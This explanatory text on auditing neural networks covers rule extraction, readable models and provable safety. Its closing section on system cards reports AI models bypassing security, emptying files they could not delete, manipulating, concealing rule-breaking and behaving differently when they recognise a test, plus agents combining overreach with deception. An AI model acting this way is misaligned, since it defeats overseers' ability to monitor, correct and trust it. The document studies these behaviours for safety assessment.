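A summary can match a network's answers without describing how the network reaches them. Cynthia Rudin (2018) gives an example from criminal justice in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin argues that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, so a linear model can't reliably separate these influences. COMPAS might depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

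In a simplified example, half the applicants for a loan live in district A and half in district B. In district A, 90% have missed a payment, compared with 10% in district B. A network rejects exactly those who have missed a payment. The rule "reject anyone from district A" then matches the network's decision for 90% of applicants, even though the network does not use the district.

The auditor can expose the difference by changing one input and holding the others fixed, whereas more tests on ordinary applicants would only confirm the 90% agreement. Moving an applicant from A to B on paper never changes the network's answer, but adding a missed payment to a clean record always does.

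The rule about districts would still correctly describe who gets rejected. It could help an auditor investigate whether people in district A are worse off, but it would mislead an auditor investigating whether the network uses addresses. Rudin therefore wants researchers to call such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

An auditor interested only in a network's answers still needs to know its method, because the auditor can test only some inputs and the method determines the answers on the rest. This is also why shared mistakes are more informative than shared correct answers. J-Miner's rules repeated about two-thirds of the classifiers' errors, but so did rules fitted to the correct labels, so even shared mistakes don't show that the rules use the network's method.

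An explanation of a wrong answer can look much like an explanation of the right one. Rudin shows two saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a classifier. One is supposed to show why a photograph might contain a Siberian husky, and the other why the same photograph might contain a transverse flute, but the maps look essentially the same. Researchers often show only the map for the correct answer, which makes the method look more convincing than it is.

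### Which claims can a summary support?

The same summary may be quite sufficient for one purpose and nearly worthless for another.

| The auditor's claim | What a high-fidelity summary contributes | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| This pattern is worth investigating | Enough by itself | Nothing yet |
| The network depends heavily on one feature | A strong lead, if a rule using that feature matches most answers | Tests that change the feature and hold the rest fixed |
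| The network never does a certain thing | Very little, unless the match is exact on every possible input | A proof, or a test of every input |
| The network is safe to use | Very little | A definition of harm, and evidence about the inputs and surroundings it will meet in use |

Extracted rules are easiest to use as a source of hypotheses, because a wrong hypothesis wastes only the time it takes to test. The rules don't need very high fidelity for this, provided that the auditor checks them against the network.

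Rules are also good at revealing a heavy dependence on one feature. Rudin describes a network for reading X-rays that picked up on the word "portable", printed on the image to identify the type of equipment. She generally opposes after-the-fact explanations, but thinks one would have exposed this problem. An auditor could confirm it by erasing the word and checking whether the answers change. If erasing it changes at least one answer in 20, then 59 random images are enough for a 95% chance of seeing a change.

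An auditor can conclude much less from a feature's absence from the rules than from its presence. A missing feature may still affect the network's output, either in rare cases or because another feature in the rules stands in for it.

To rule out a behaviour, an auditor has to know what the network does on every input. An exact rule set can provide this for a small network, such as one with a few categorical inputs. For a larger network, 30,000 tests in which the behaviour never appears can support the claim that it affects fewer than one in 10,000 inputs drawn from the test distribution. A service that handles a million requests a day could still produce the behaviour nearly 100 times daily.

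Certifying safety requires even more information, because an auditor can't tell from a list of outputs alone which ones are harmful. Whether an output is harmful may depend on who receives it and what other systems do with it. A summary chosen by the audited party can also mislead the auditor, even if every figure in it is correct.

### Using a readable model from the start

For high-stakes decisions, Rudin proposes using models that people can read instead of explaining opaque models after the fact. If the rules are themselves the model, their fidelity is 100% by definition.

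Her main example is a list of three rules produced by CORELS. It predicts an arrest within two years if a person is

- male and aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- someone with more than three prior offences.

The rule list predicts no arrest if none of its rules apply. On data from Broward County in Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Because the rules are readable, anyone can see that they use age and sex and can object to that, but being readable doesn't make them fair.

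Shorter models also leave less room for data-entry errors, which an audit of the model alone would miss. If people enter 1% of the factors incorrectly, a form with 130 factors has a 73% chance of containing at least one error, compared with 3% for a form with three factors.

CORELS chooses the rule list with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to correct more than 1% of the training cases to be included, so the rule set would omit any rule for a one-in-10,000 exception. If the rules summarize a network, that omission would hide something the network does. This problem doesn't arise when the rules make the decisions themselves, because the model then does only what its rules say.

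Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Interpretable results helped the team find faults in the data and correct false assumptions, which improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm would have. She writes that she has not found a high-stakes application that needs a fully opaque model.

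This argument is strong for records with meaningful fields, such as age or the number of missed payments, and Rudin limits her claim about similar accuracy mainly to such data. She makes a weaker claim about image classifiers, which she thinks can be made partly readable without losing accuracy. Results for other kinds of data are less encouraging. For example, Frosst and Hinton's soft decision tree was much less accurate than their networks at recognising letters.

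COMPAS is also an unusual example because experts designed it by hand, and Rudin notes that it would probably be readable if its owner published it. The comparison shows that a secret tool may be no better than a simple public one, but it is weak evidence that rules can replace neural networks. Adopting the three rules also would not explain the decisions that COMPAS has already influenced, because two models with the same error rates can be wrong about different people.

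An auditor who can run the network can check whether an explanation agrees with it on a particular case, and set the explanation aside when it doesn't. Rudin's objection that nobody can trust an explanation that is wrong 10% of the time is therefore partly overstated too. Comparing answers can't detect cases where they agree for different reasons, so the COMPAS example is the better argument against explaining opaque models.

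Rudin suggests two rules for governments. The stronger would ban opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. She accepts that this could discourage companies if governments applied it too broadly. The weaker would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. This second rule seems easier to adopt because it would show how much accuracy, if any, is lost by using a readable model in each case, without assuming that none is.

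### Deploying the extracted program

Another option is to train a network, extract a program from it, and let the program do the work. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose this for very powerful AI. Their plan has four steps:

1. Use machine learning to discover the knowledge and algorithms that a task requires.
2. Have people, with help from AI, write a formal specification of what the system may and may not do.
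3. Have AI write a program that does the task, either from scratch or by translating what a trained network has learned.
4. Have AI produce a proof that the program meets the specification, and allow hardware to run the program only if the proof is valid.

A proof is easy to check even when it is very hard to find. The paper mentions a mathematical proof checker written in only 300 lines of Python. People therefore wouldn't need to trust the AI that wrote the program and the proof, as long as they trusted the checker and the specification.

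Fidelity no longer matters under this plan, because the program makes the decisions instead of the network. The program can differ from the network as long as it is good enough. Tegmark and Omohundro expect no "performance hit" from the switch. They argue that neural networks excel at learning because training can adjust their weights gradually, but that this advantage ends when training does, so ordinary software could then run the same algorithm just as efficiently.

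The argument is plausible about speed, but it assumes that someone has already found the algorithm in a form that a proof can handle. A trained network is already a program, made of multiplications and additions, but the plan needs a different program that performs as well and is much easier to verify. Tegmark and Omohundro say that the insides of language models look "far too messy" for easy verification, and that explaining all of one's own knowledge as code may require human-level intelligence. As an alternative, they propose having a separate AI study the network's weights.

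Existing results suggest that replacing a network with extracted rules can greatly reduce performance. In the tumour-type task, using ECLAIRE's rules instead of the network would almost double the errors in ranking patients of the two types. In letter recognition, the network was 95% accurate, while ECLAIRE's standard rules were right only a little more than half the time. On small tables of medical data, the rules sometimes do better than the network. For example, the short rules evolved by the 2026 NeuroRule handled unusual breast cancer patients better. These methods extract plain rules, and an AI that could write any program might do much better. Tegmark and Omohundro propose a suitable test, which is to train networks on the output of known programs, such as sorting algorithms, and then try to recover the programs.

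Better theorem-proving AI would help directly with the proofs, but less with deciding what to prove. It's fairly easy to specify that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that "don't drive humanity extinct" is much harder to specify, and suggest starting with problems such as computer security.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) collects several objections to provably safe AI. AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in the paper, points out that a proof about a real machine depends on current physics and might stop applying when physics changes. He also suspects that any system simple enough for such a proof would need an infeasible amount of computation. Another passage suggests that proving anything non-trivial about an extremely complex system is probably impossible.

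That last objection seems too strong. Tegmark and Omohundro mention that people have proved important properties of seL4, the core of an operating system, though only with "gargantuan effort". Goertzel's point about physics is harder to answer. A proof applies to a model of the world, and someone has to establish by other means that the model is accurate.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that if no proof exists that a computer has a safety property, there must be a way to violate that property. This is right in principle for a machine with finitely many states, because checking every state would count as a proof. But that proof may be far too long for anyone to produce, so an auditor who can't find one hasn't shown that the system is unsafe.

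### Proving properties of the network itself

An auditor can also leave the network in place and prove something limited about it. For example, suppose the auditor wants to know whether Craven's example unit, with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a threshold of 9, can ever fire when x1 is off. The other inputs can contribute at most 4 + 4 = 8, which is below the threshold, so it can't. This one addition covers all 16 combinations of the other inputs, without a rule set or random tests.

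A summary can still help by suggesting what to prove. All three of the unit's extracted rules require x1, so a reader would ask whether x1 is always necessary. A proof that it is would not depend on the rules. If the rules were wrong about x1, the proof would fail, and the auditor would have lost only some time.

Proving a property of the network works less well when the network is large, because quick bounds can be too loose, as in Thrun's interval analysis, and exact checking can be infeasible. The property must also be stated precisely. "Raising the applicant's income never turns an approval into a rejection" is precise enough to prove, but "the medical advice is never misleading" isn't unless someone first defines "misleading" in terms of the network's inputs and outputs.

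Tegmark and Omohundro describe a version that doesn't require analysing the network. Someone could require an opaque system to supply a safety proof with each action it recommends, and a simple device would check the proof before allowing the action. One of their examples is an aeroplane that won't fly into buildings. A network could choose the route by any method, provided it supplied a proof that the route avoided every building on the map.

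Here the auditor has to examine the checker, the hardware and the map, which may be much easier than examining the network. But if the map is out of date, the plane could still hit a new building even though the proof is correct. The proof also covers only the stated property, so the plane could avoid every building and still run out of fuel. This is probably the most practical of the options for a narrow, well-defined danger. It is much less useful for a chatbot, because most of the ways its answers could cause harm have no formal definition.

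### What developers and reviewers use interpretability for

AI developers publish system cards, reports on how they tested a new model. In 2026, Anthropic's cards included evidence from inside the models as well as from their behaviour. In the February card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it "experimented with" several interpretability methods as part of its alignment assessment, which examines whether a model behaves as its developers intend. One method was attribution graphs, which circuit tracing produces.

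Two outside summaries describe how the company used such methods on its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. *White-Box Interpretability* reports that an automated system flagged training transcripts in which particular features were unusually active, which turned up cases of manipulation and of bypassing security. In one case, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model proposed emptying some files because it couldn't delete them. This method finds transcripts that deserve a closer look, but the label is a short description of the feature and could be wrong.

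*Section 4a* reports that features related to breaking rules and concealment were often active during such actions, even when the model's written reasoning gave no sign of it. The June card for Mythos 5 says Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware that certain reckless or destructive actions are transgressive while it takes them. In these cases, the behaviour was already known, and the internal evidence helped to interpret it.

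In the cards, this evidence also helps determine how far to trust the behavioural tests. The September card for Mythos 5.1 puts its analysis of the model's internals under the heading "Reliability of this alignment assessment". The main concern is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how the November card for Mythos 5.2 measured evaluation awareness. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to a real choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

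The article criticises the card for barely estimating how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. If the model had not suspected a test, anywhere from none to all of those choices could have been harmful, and an auditor can't tell from the 43% alone where in that range the truth lies.

In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI emphasises other evidence. It relies on alignment evaluations, though it says evaluation awareness is one of their limitations. It has also added monitoring for misaligned behaviour wherever outside users run the model with tools, and reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

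Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes different claims about common and rare behaviour. It claims that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour pervasively is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. For severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, it claims that the expected harm is low, but lists as a limitation that such problems may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. This is consistent with how random testing works, since it is good at finding behaviour that occurs everywhere but can easily miss behaviour with a rare trigger.

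Outside reviewers often see less than the developer. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. They say they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they were judging the company's own account of its evidence. They also say that Anthropic could veto publication, but that it redacted nothing and their conclusions did not change during its review.

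METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, for which METR had wider access. *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a summary of that study, reports that 25 of 44 incidents involved both overreach and deception, and that interpretability tools found active features for "strategic manipulation". The interpretability finding was supporting evidence about incidents that people had already identified.

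When tests and internal evidence leave doubts, an outside group may also rely on a model's record in public use. In an earlier review, in March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It doubted that the alignment assessment was sensitive enough, because the model might have recognised the tests and the assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour. It recommended deeper investigation of evaluation awareness and hidden misaligned reasoning. METR also said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.
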